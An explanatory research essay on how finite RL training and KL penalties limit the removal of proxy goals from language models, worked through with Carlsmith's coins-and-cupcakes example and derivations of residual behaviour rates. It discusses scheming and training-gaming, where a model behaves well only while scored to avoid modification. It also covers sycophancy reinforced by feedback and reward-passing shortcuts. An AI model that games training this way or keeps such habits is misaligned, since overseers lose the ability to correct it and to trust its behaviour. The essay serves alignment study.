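# Finite training and KL penalties as limits on removing divergent dispositions

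## The removal argument and its assumption that training finishes

Developers train an AI model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The removal argument holds that a model which openly pursues the wrong goal during training will not keep that goal for long, because pursuing it lowers the score, each lower score leads to a correction, and the corrections add up until the goal is gone. The argument matters most in the debate over scheming, the possibility that an advanced model performs well in training only as a way to gain power later. If the argument works, it rules out a large class of models with the wrong goals and leaves mainly those that hide their goals.

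The argument holds only if training runs long enough. Language model training stops after a limited number of updates, and developers often add a KL penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. Some background is needed to ask precisely how much of a wrong goal these two limits leave behind.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A large language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model does little more than continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages after pretraining, gives the example of the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about state governors, a gambling law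 and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

Those later stages make up post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by predicting the next token, but on example answers that its developers have chosen. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs, and each receives a numerical reward. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates from a batch of examples how tiny changes to the parameters would affect the score, takes a small step in the direction that improves it,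 and repeats.

Developers usually keep a copy of the starting model for comparison, called the reference model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a frozen copy of either the fine-tuned model or the pretrained one. It can also be an earlier checkpoint from the RL run, as Lambert notes, so the reference model may already have had some RL.

The usual measure of how far a model has moved from its reference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $P$ for the distribution of outputs from the model in training and $Q$ for the distribution from the reference model:

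$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence compares the current model with the reference using the ratio of each output's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference. It is the average logarithm of that ratio, with each output weighted by how often the current model produces it. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and natural logarithms give it in nats. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so training code samples outputs from the current model and averages the difference in log-probability.

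The divergence depends on the order of the two models, even though people call it a distance. Suppose the reference model chooses option A 80% of the time and option B 20% of the time, and the trained model always chooses A. The divergence is $\ln(1/0.8)$, about 0.22 nats. If the roles are swapped, so that the reference model always chooses A and the trained model chooses B 20% of the time, the divergence is infinite. Dropping an existing habit can therefore add far less divergence than acquiring one that had no probability.

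A KL penalty subtracts this quantity from the reward, so that training aims at

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left( \pi(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x) \right)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an output, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. Developers add it because a reward model is only a rough stand-in for what they want, and a model that chases it too hard can end up repeating itself, switching languages or writing nonsense. Whatever the penalty does to wrong goals is a side effect.

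### Gold coins and gold cupcakes

The standard illustration of a wrong goal in this debate comes from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced models would scheme. Developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. Coins are the only gold things in its training environment, so the model could learn to pursue gold things in general and score just as well. If the developers then put the model where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins, and still reward only the coins, a model that pursues gold things will take the cupcakes and lose reward, while one that pursues coins will keep collecting them.

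"Gold things in general" is a proxy goal, one that correlates with the rewarded goal but differs from it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal more formally as a reward function whose best behaviour resembles that of the true goal in most training situations but departs from it radically in some new ones. Its example is an agent that should go to the cheese but learns to go to the corner, where the cheese is in most training layouts. The general phenomenon is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

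Saying what a model "wants" can be shorthand for what it does and how often. From here on, a disposition means a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, measured by its frequency. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, experimenters put agents trained in several stages into unfamiliar environments containing two objects, and build a distribution of preferences from the agents' choices.

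So here is the coin case with numbers. On inputs where a coin and a cupcake are both within reach, the model takes the cupcake 20% of the time and the coin the other 80%. A coin earns 1 and a cupcake earns 0. The model therefore averages 0.8 on these inputs when it could average 1, and the reward gap, the difference in reward between the wanted behaviour and the other one, is 1. (The numbers are stipulated and come from no experiment. A rate of 20%, where a pure gold-seeker would take the easier cupcake every time, fits Carlsmith's expectation that real models will mix several motivations.)

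If such inputs occur in training, taking the cupcake is a divergent disposition, because it earns less reward on them than the model could otherwise get. According to the removal argument, training eliminates this kind of disposition.

### The argument in five premises

Carlsmith makes the argument in passing in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of the same report. He is responding to the worry that a model might pick up a drive such as curiosity or a taste for power because such drives are useful in many tasks. He replies that it does not seem hard to include training episodes in which following the drive lowers reward, and that a model that is not training-gaming "will just go for it and get modified".

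Training-gaming means performing well because the model understands the training process and aims at its reward. Such a model might leave the cupcake alone for as long as anyone was scoring it, to avoid the modification, so the removal argument is restricted to models that do not hold back in this way.

Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The divergence occurs on inputs that training contains.
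2. The reward registers it, so that the divergent behaviour scores lower than the wanted one.
3. Updates act on that difference and make the divergent behaviour less likely.
4. A better alternative is reachable from the current model by small changes.
5. Training continues until the divergence is gone.

The conclusion is that no proxy goal survives in a form that visibly lowers reward on the training inputs.

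For the coin model, premise 1 requires that cupcakes appear in training. Developers can add them on purpose. Carlsmith calls this "mundane" adversarial training, which uses ordinary inputs chosen to separate the rewarded goal from its likely proxies. Carlsmith's main doubt is that developers may not think of all the proxies worth testing, especially without tools for looking inside the model.

Premise 2 fails whenever the scoring either does not detect the fault or rewards it. Lambert reports that after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o affirmed a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. He notes that preference data can reinforce such agreement when it gives too much weight to being supportive. Such flattery is undesirable, but it is not divergent under a reward that favors it, so training strengthens it and a longer run would strengthen it further.

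Premise 3 reflects how many RL methods work. They compare the reward for each sampled output with the average reward for that input. Here the average is 0.8, so a coin's reward is 0.2 above average and a cupcake's is 0.8 below. The update therefore makes the coin more likely and the cupcake less likely. Its effect on other inputs is less certain. It could weaken the model's attraction to gold things in general, or it could teach the model something as narrow as avoiding cupcakes in this room.

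Premise 4 is needed because SGD changes a model in small steps, so it finds an improvement only if the steps towards it also improve the score. Carlsmith raises this point as an objection to the idea that SGD could turn an ordinary model into a schemer, but the same condition applies to leading a model away from a proxy goal. The coin model meets the condition because it already takes the coin four times in five, so updates only have to strengthen an existing behaviour. A model that never took the coin would receive only zero rewards, and RL would have nothing to reinforce. Any change that brings full reward on the training inputs satisfies the premise, even if it leads to a slightly different proxy rather than the goal the developers intended.

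All of this shows that the cupcake rate falls. It does not show that the rate reaches zero, and for that the argument needs premise 5, usually in the form of an assumption that training converges. Convergence here means the point at which further training on the same objective no longer changes the model. (With a KL penalty in the objective, even convergence need not bring the rate to zero, because the model settles where reward and penalty balance.)

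Practitioners use "convergence" more loosely. Lambert reports that one stage in the training of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran RL "until convergence" on a variety of benchmarks. A flat benchmark score is much weaker evidence that training has finished than a model that has stopped changing. Suppose one training input in a thousand offers a cupcake and the model otherwise performs perfectly. With its full 20% habit, it averages 0.9998 out of 1. Removing the habit would add only 0.0002, which would be very hard to see in the noise of a training curve, so the run could look finished before the habit had changed at all. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* argues more generally that when situations that distinguish a proxy from the true goal are rare, pursuing the proxy is nearly optimal, and standard methods may settle on it because they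 maximise average reward only approximately.

Whether premise 5 is harmless depends on how fast training removes the disposition. One passage in Carlsmith suggests the speed people have in mind. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ goals that would lead to scheming for every one that would not. Carlsmith observes that a hundred extra updates would be enough to overcome those odds if each at least halved the remaining candidates, and that a hundred updates can take little compute. If each update likewise halved the coin model's cupcake habit, eight updates would take it from 20% to below 0.1%, and any realistic training budget would be enough. But the halving is an illustrative assumption, and premises 1 to 4 don't specify a rate. They would also be satisfied by an update that cut the habit by a thousandth of its current value, and it would take about 700 of those to halve it once.

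Carlsmith gives reasons for optimism about training out goals that reduce reward, but leaves open whether the training pressure will be strong enough, and the adversarial inputs thorough enough, to do this in practice.

### Slack

Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean the room that training leaves a model to earn less than the maximum reward. A low-slack process keeps pushing the model towards the most reward it can earn, while a high-slack process tolerates behaviour that earns less. *On "slack" in training* compares two employers: a finance firm that dismisses anyone whose profits dip, and a firm whose staff drink at lunch, follow their own projects and need to make some money only some of the time. Carlsmith admits to having no good way of making the idea much more precise and suspects that it could mislead. Still, the idea helps show when the removal argument is strong. If a model earns less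 reward than it could, that is a strong reason to expect it to disappear under low slack, but a poor one under high slack.

How hard training presses is a separate matter from how varied its inputs are, and Carlsmith is careful to keep the two apart. Crossing them for the coin case gives four outcomes:

| | Training shows only coins | Training also shows cupcakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Low slack** | Coin-seekers and gold-seekers both survive | Coin-seekers survive, gold-seekers do not |
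| **High slack** | Both survive, along with models that waste time or sometimes chase red things | Gold-seekers may survive, at some rate |

Only the vertical difference in the table depends on the amount of training. A developer with cupcakes in the data can reduce slack by running more updates, and Carlsmith thinks developers can plausibly control slack by training for longer and on more data. But if the data contain only coins, no number of updates will separate the coin-seeker from the gold-seeker, since the two earn exactly the same reward. Carlsmith calls goals of this kind "max reward", and they survive even perfect convergence. More data helps against them only if it includes new kinds of input.

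The removal argument therefore does not apply to max-reward proxies, because premise 1 does not hold for them, and premise 5 has no bearing on them. They may well be the more dangerous group, since, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour in deployment, depending on what motivated it. But if a model never encountered a cupcake in training, its grabbing cupcakes after release is no evidence that training stopped too early.

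Slack can preserve good dispositions as well as bad ones. If human raters sometimes reward a misleading answer, a model that tends to be honest gets less reward than it could, and the same slack that preserves the cupcake habit preserves its honesty. Some people find this reassuring, but Carlsmith regards it as close to wishful thinking, because slack mostly adds uncertainty about which goals a model ends up with, and uncertainty is a weak reason to expect good ones. That seems right for slack alone, but less so if the starting model already leaned towards honesty, because we would then know where the dispositions that survived training came from.

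### A strong and a weak reading

If premises 1 to 4 hold but premise 5 fails, because the run ends early or a KL penalty limits how far the model changes, a divergent disposition could be said to survive in two quite different senses.

On the strong reading, practical limits leave divergent dispositions largely intact. The coin model takes the cupcake 20% of the time before post-training and perhaps 15% of the time after. The removal argument would then be a poor guide to real training, and a simple test would show this, because the model would take the cupcake in about fifteen of a hundred test inputs that included one.

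On the weak reading, the limits only keep the rate from reaching zero, so it drops from 20% to 1% or 0.1% and stays there. The removal argument would then be right that training lowers the rate and nearly right about the result. At 0.1%, a test of a hundred inputs would have about a 90% chance of showing no cupcakes taken, but a model that met a million such inputs in use would take about a thousand. How much that matters depends on what behavior the cupcake stands for.

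The answer may differ between dispositions. One habit might lower reward by a full point on one training input in ten, while another lowers it by a hundredth of a point on one in ten thousand. Both satisfy the first two premises, because both lower reward on inputs that training contains. If the model shows each habit equally often on the inputs where it lowers reward, the first reduces average reward by 100,000 times as much as the second.

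## What a KL penalty leaves in place

The KL penalty is easier to analyse than finite training because the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. If training runs until it reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, this solution gives the residual rate of any disposition, meaning how often it still appears after training meant to remove it. Real runs may stop well before that point, so the numbers below describe what the penalty alone would preserve.

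### The exact optimum

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ drops out of the notation. Training looks for the output probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

while still adding up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard tool for a constraint of this kind. Setting the derivative for each output to zero gives

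$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every output, $\ln \pi(y)$ must equal $\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating both sides gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

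So each output's probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is one.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves in one line that $\pi^*$ is a maximum, which a zero derivative alone doesn't guarantee. For any distribution $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximum.

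Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, but it cancels in a comparison of two outputs. Let $D$ be the divergent behaviour, $W$ the wanted one and $\Delta$ the reward gap between them. Then

$$\frac{\pi^*(D)}{\pi^*(W)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(W)}\; e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

On a logarithmic scale, training lowers the odds of the divergent behaviour by $\Delta/\beta$, and where they end up depends on where they started.

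The coin model starts with one cupcake for every four coins (odds of 0.25), and the reward gap is 1. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds by $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, and the cupcake rate falls from 20% to 8.4%. At $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 3.3%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{-10}$ and the rate falls to about 0.001%, or one cupcake in 88,000 opportunities. Either the strong or the weak reading can therefore be correct for the same habit, depending on $\beta$.

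No finite reward gap takes the rate to zero, because $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$ is always positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a formal result that if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. Each cut of a given size in the cupcake rate gains the same amount of reward, but the slope of the KL penalty grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, so at some point a further cut would add more penalty than reward. With no penalty ($\beta = 0$), this limit no longer applies, and *Lecture 10*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty.

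### What β means without the scale of the reward

Whether a $\beta$ of 0.1 is a weak penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio $\Delta/\beta$ enters the formula. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, since it cancels. A run with $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1 therefore weakens the cupcake habit as much as a run with $\beta = 1$ and the same rewards rescaled to between 0 and 10.

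The residual rate therefore depends on two numbers, the starting rate and $\Delta/\beta$:

| Rate in the reference model | $\Delta/\beta = 0.1$ | $\Delta/\beta = 1$ | $\Delta/\beta = 2$ | $\Delta/\beta = 5$ | $\Delta/\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0.14% | 0.007% | 0.00005% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0.17% | 0.001% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 97.3% | 93.1% | 40% | 0.45% |

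The left-hand column covers habits that lower reward only slightly. If a habit lowers reward by a hundredth of a point and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $\Delta/\beta$ is 0.1, and training to full convergence would reduce the habit's frequency only from 20% to 18.4%.

A developer can also use the formula to find the reward gap needed to bring a disposition from reference odds $o$ down to target odds $t$, which is $\beta \ln(o/t)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, reducing the cupcake rate from 20% to 0.1% requires a gap of 0.55, and reducing it to one in a million requires 1.24. Each further factor of ten adds only about 0.23. A developer who controls the scoring and has already noticed the problem can easily create gaps of this size.

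### Dispositions with many possible outputs

A disposition rarely corresponds to a single output. A model can flatter a user in countless wordings, or reach the cupcake by many routes. Summing the optimum over all the outputs in each class gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(D)}{\pi^*(W)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(W)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid D\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid W\right]}$$

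where each average weights outputs by how often the reference model produces them. When $\beta$ is small, the best-scoring outputs dominate these averages, even if they are rare.

Suppose the automatic check wrongly scores a cupcake as a coin whenever the model approaches it from the left. The reference model approaches from the left in 1% of its cupcake cases, so a cupcake now earns 0.01 on average, hardly more than before. Premise 2 of the removal argument (that the reward registers the divergence) therefore fails for only a small part of the class. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal cupcake rate is 0.25%, about 220 times what it would be with a perfect check, and the model comes from the left in more than 99% of the remaining cupcake cases. Lowering $\beta$ further barely helps, because cupcakes approached from the left earn full reward.

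Variation in reward can protect a disposition even without a faulty check. Say the wanted behaviour always earns 0.8, while half of the divergent outputs earn 1 and the other half earn nothing. The divergent class is clearly worse on average, at 0.5. Yet at $\beta = 0.1$ a disposition that starts at 20% rises to 48%, because training can drop its bad outputs and keep the good ones. At $\beta = 1$ it would fall slightly, to 17%. (This applies only to differences between outputs. If the same output sometimes scores well by luck, what enters the formula is its expected reward, so luck gives no protection.)

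The effect takes time, though, because training has to change the mix of outputs inside each class. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a stretch of training in which that mix stays fixed. It groups outputs into strategies and proves that the KL divergence between output distributions then equals the divergence between strategy distributions. Each strategy behaves like one output with one reward, and the equilibrium has the same exponential form. During that stretch, a strategy's average reward determines how much training raises or lowers its probability, and the cupcakes taken from the left would hardly protect the habit.

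Extreme errors in a reward model can also be common enough to make an exponential average like $\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$ infinite, in which case the errors are usually called heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with heavy-tailed errors, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. They also prove that, with light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can make the optimal model arbitrarily useful. The errors appeared light-tailed in the existing reward models they measured, so the heavy-tailed result is mainly a warning about future sources of reward.

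### Behaviours that earn the same reward

If two outputs earn exactly the same reward, $\Delta$ is zero and their probability ratio at the optimum is the same as in the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the variety of a model's answers. In RL with automatic checks, every correct answer typically earns the same reward, so an unusual correct solution stays as rare, relative to the usual one, as it was before training. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering $\beta$ does not change this.

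The same result applies to bad habits that the reward doesn't detect. Suppose a model answers a maths question by honest derivation 30% of the time, reaches the right answer by a shortcut that wouldn't work elsewhere 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. The reward depends only on the final answer. At $\beta = 0.1$ the wrong answers almost disappear, while honest derivation and the shortcut keep their ratio of three to one. The shortcut's share therefore rises from 10% to 25%, although nothing in training favoured it over honest derivation.

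To remedy lost variety, GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces until they are as likely as the common ones. By the log-odds rule, the extra reward needed is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. In their experiments on language models and on models that generate molecules, this increased variety without lowering quality. However, the method would not remove the shortcut, because it relies on the reward to identify good outputs. It would count the shortcut as another good solution and could increase its share further. To remove the shortcut, developers need a reward that distinguishes it from honest work.

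### How little it costs to remove a rare habit

There is a good argument that, for many of the starting model's dispositions, the KL penalty is not a strong protection.

Suppose the reference model shows a behaviour with probability $p$ and training removes it entirely. The cheapest way is to leave the proportions among all other outputs as they were, so that each becomes more likely by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. The KL divergence is then

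$$-\ln(1 - p)$$

In the coin model, with $p = 0.2$, removing the behaviour completely produces a KL divergence of 0.22 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for never taking another cupcake is 0.022 points of reward, while the gain is 0.2 points, nine times as much. When $p$ is small, the divergence is close to $p$ itself, so for $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.01 nats. The gain from removing a rare habit and the penalty for removing it both shrink in proportion to its rate, so its rarity does not protect it. Complete removal yields a better result than leaving the habit alone whenever the reward gap is noticeably larger than $\beta$.

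The penalty for losing a cupcake habit is this small because KL divergence is asymmetric. *ARMOR* (2026), which tests KL penalties in long RL runs, notes that the penalty applies when the trained model produces outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but not when it stops producing outputs the reference model would have produced.

The KL penalty increases with divergence but doesn't cap it, so losing one habit doesn't stop a model from losing others. If several habits are independent of each other in the reference model and their rewards add up, the log-odds of each fall by its own reward gap divided by $\beta$, regardless of the others.

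It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the penalty protects nothing.

 

Dominant dispositions are harder to remove. Removing a behaviour with $p = 0.99$ requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, because the model has to move nearly all its probability onto things it previously did 1% of the time. In the table, when $\Delta/\beta$ is 2, a disposition that starts at 99% only falls to 93%, while one that starts at 20% falls to 3.3%. If the wanted behaviour starts at one in a million, a one-point reward gap at $\beta = 0.1$ still leaves the divergent behaviour at about 98%.

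The objection therefore seems right about rare dispositions that clearly earn less reward, and the coin model's habit is one of them whenever $\beta$ is small. The KL penalty preserves behaviour that the reference model produces most of the time, and behaviour whose reward gap is small compared with $\beta$.

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent new behaviour either. Raising a behaviour from probability $p$ to certainty requires a KL divergence of $-\ln p$ nats, which grows slowly as $p$ shrinks, from 4.6 for one in a hundred to 13.8 for one in a million. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that the constraint is no longer reliable when it holds an advanced agent close to a model that predicts what a trusted agent would do. They judged the systems of the time too weak to show the failure exactly, but found some evidence for its relevance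 when they fine-tuned a language model.

### Algorithms that follow a different rule

The exponential formula is exact for the objective above, but developers' code may optimise something slightly different. An important example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek R1. For each prompt, it samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adds a KL penalty in a form that is easy to estimate from samples.

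In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) examined the points at which this algorithm would stop changing the model. They found that near such a point, the penalty's gradient matches that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, so the loss of existing behaviour does matter. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace a related mismatch to the penalty term, which lacks a weight needed to correct for sampling outputs from an older version of the model.

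Vojnovic and Yun derive a closed-form expression for the final probabilities when a prompt has two possible answers and groups are large. Applied to the coin model, their formula gives a cupcake rate of 3.0% at $\beta = 1$, compared with 8.4% under the exponential rule. At $\beta = 0.1$ their formula gives the higher rate, 0.04% compared with 0.001%. For small $\beta$, their residual rate is roughly $\beta^2$ times the starting rate, so it falls much more slowly than an exponential as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 0.04$, which they cite as the default in a widely used training library, the exponential rule gives a rate of practically zero, while their formula gives about 64 cupcakes per million opportunities.

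Dominant dispositions, by contrast, lose most of their protection. Vojnovic and Yun prove that the better answer ends up with probability at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ if its starting probability was above zero, however small. At $\beta = 0.1$, the worse answer can keep at most about 1%.

Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for part of this. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses the same normalisation but keeps the KL penalty in its usual direction. For rewards of 0 or 1, the log-odds rule still holds in each round of training, except that the reward gap becomes one divided by the standard deviation of the previous model's rewards. As failures become rarer, the standard deviation shrinks and the effective gap grows. The coin model starts with an effective gap of 2.5. At $\beta = 1$, one round takes its cupcake rate from 20% to 2%, a second takes it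 to 0.02%, and a third makes it too small to matter. (Each round here means solving the penalised problem completely, not making one small update.)

At $\beta = 1$, the same habit settles at 8.4%, 3.0% or practically zero, depending on how the algorithm normalises rewards and computes the penalty. Without these details, readers can infer little about residual rates from a published $\beta$.

### Principled prior or practical device

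*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the optimum as a Bayesian update of the reference model, so that staying near the reference model is part of the aim. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the strength of the evidence, then rescales. The optimum has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. RL with a KL penalty then amounts to variational inference, a search for the closest achievable approximation to the updated distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the equivalence was already known from older work that treats control as inference.

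On this reading, $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference in reward counts as evidence. A one-point advantage is evidence of about 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. A residual cupcake rate is the part of the prior that remains after strong but inconclusive evidence.

Korbak and colleagues defend the prior because pure reward maximisation puts all probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and they think a language model should keep a varied distribution. They also describe how to rule out some outputs completely. For a dialogue system that must never curse, developers can define a target distribution that assigns zero probability to every text containing a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. In the log-odds rule, this corresponds to an infinite reward gap. They admit that their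 account is little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$, and that it does not yet explain why reward has been observed to grow roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, disagreed with the argument in a discussion among alignment researchers. He thinks developers should often want a model to converge on the single output that looks best, and should put variety into the reward if they want it. On this view, staying close to the original distribution is more of a hack, useful because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to stay accurate. Others in the discussion agreed that almost any method of limiting change might work just as well.

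The other side replied that developers may never manage to reward something as complex as telling the truth, and that staying close to existing human text is then an important safeguard against bad feedback. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) develops this position at length. It treats a pretrained model as a predictor and the KL penalty as a way to get its predictions under some condition. It concedes, however, that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

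Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether to trust the reward or the starting model, and the answer can vary between dispositions. If raters sometimes reward misleading answers, a prior that favours honesty is useful. But the removal argument concerns cases where the reward correctly marks a behaviour as worse. In those cases Christiano's view looks stronger, because the formula preserves the cupcake habit in the same way it preserves honesty, and calling the reference model a prior gives no reason to keep the habit.

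### Only on training prompts

The discussion so far concerns one prompt at a time, but the full objective averages over prompts. Mroueh, like Vojnovic and Yun, writes the penalty as an average over the prompts used in training. If a model trains only on maths problems, the penalty applies only to changes in how it answers maths problems. The same updates could change its medical advice by any amount without increasing the penalty. They might also leave that advice exactly as it was, but that would depend on how the network generalises. A KL penalty on maths prompts therefore gives no direct protection to the model's dispositions elsewhere, good or bad.

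If one training prompt in a thousand offers a cupcake, the reward and the penalty on those prompts each get a weight of one thousandth in the averages. The optimal cupcake rate on those prompts at $\beta = 1$ is therefore still 8.4%, the same as if every prompt offered one. This assumes that the model can adjust its behaviour on each prompt separately, an idealisation that Mroueh makes explicit by optimising over all possible distributions rather than over a network's parameters. The rarity of the prompts does greatly affect how many updates a model needs to reach the optimum.

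## What a limited number of updates and samples leaves in place

A training run can also fail to remove a divergent disposition because it ends too soon. How much of the disposition remains depends on how quickly each update reduces it. Under the most basic RL method, updates have much less effect as the disposition becomes rare.

### How fast the cupcake habit falls

Give the coin model a single adjustable number $z$, the log-odds (or logit) of taking the cupcake. Its cupcake rate is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its average reward is the reward for a coin minus $\Delta p$. Policy gradient, the basic method behind most RL for language models, changes $z$ in proportion to the effect on average reward. With step size $\eta$, and time $t$ counted in updates,

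$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\eta \Delta\, p(1-p)$$

A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \Delta\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

The rate enters squared because rarity slows removal in two ways. When the model seldom takes the cupcake, few sampled outputs lead training to lower $z$. And when $p$ is small, lowering $z$ by a given amount hardly changes $p$.

Integrating gives the time needed to go from rate $p_0$ to rate $p_1$:

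$$\eta \Delta\, t = F(p_0) - F(p_1), \qquad F(p) = \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p} + 2 \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If time is measured in units of $1/(\eta\Delta)$ updates, reducing the habit's frequency from 50% to 10% takes about 13 units, from 10% to 1% about 95, and from 1% to 0.1% about 905. The coin model, which starts at 20%, reaches 1% after about 102 units but needs about 1,006 to reach 0.1%. Once the habit is rare, each halving takes about twice as long as the one before. Carlsmith's illustration, in which every update halves what remains, is therefore far too optimistic for this method.

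The formula is symmetric, so a disposition near 99% also moves slowly. It takes 95 units to fall to 90% because the model rarely samples the alternative that training should reinforce.

All these times assume that every prompt offers a cupcake. If only one in a thousand does, the 102 units become 102,000. Reducing the reward gap from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of updates by another hundred.

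### What the convergence theorems guarantee

For small $p$, the formula makes the rate fall roughly as $1/(\eta\Delta t)$. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves the general version for models that have a separate logit for each option and follow the exact gradient. The shortfall from maximum reward after $t$ updates is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best option has at any point in training. For large $t$, the shortfall is also at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up, so plain policy gradient converges no faster than in proportion to $1/t$.

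The constant $c$ can matter more than the rate. Mei and colleagues simulated three options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the options' initial probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, training came close to the best option within 100 updates. When they were 1%, 5% and 94%, training took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best option. Both good options beat the initial average reward of about 0.15, so training reinforced both, and the more common one grew faster. The second-best option is a divergent disposition in this example, and stopping after a few hundred updates would have left it far more common than before training.

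The worst case is much worse with long chains of decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem where the number of updates needed can grow faster than exponentially with the length of the chain, even with at most three actions in each situation, a uniform starting policy and exact gradients. The model cannot learn the right action in one situation until it has learned the right action in another, and the number of updates needed at each link is at least roughly the number needed at the previous link raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, 1,000 updates at one link would mean about 32,000 at the next and 5.6 million at the one after that.

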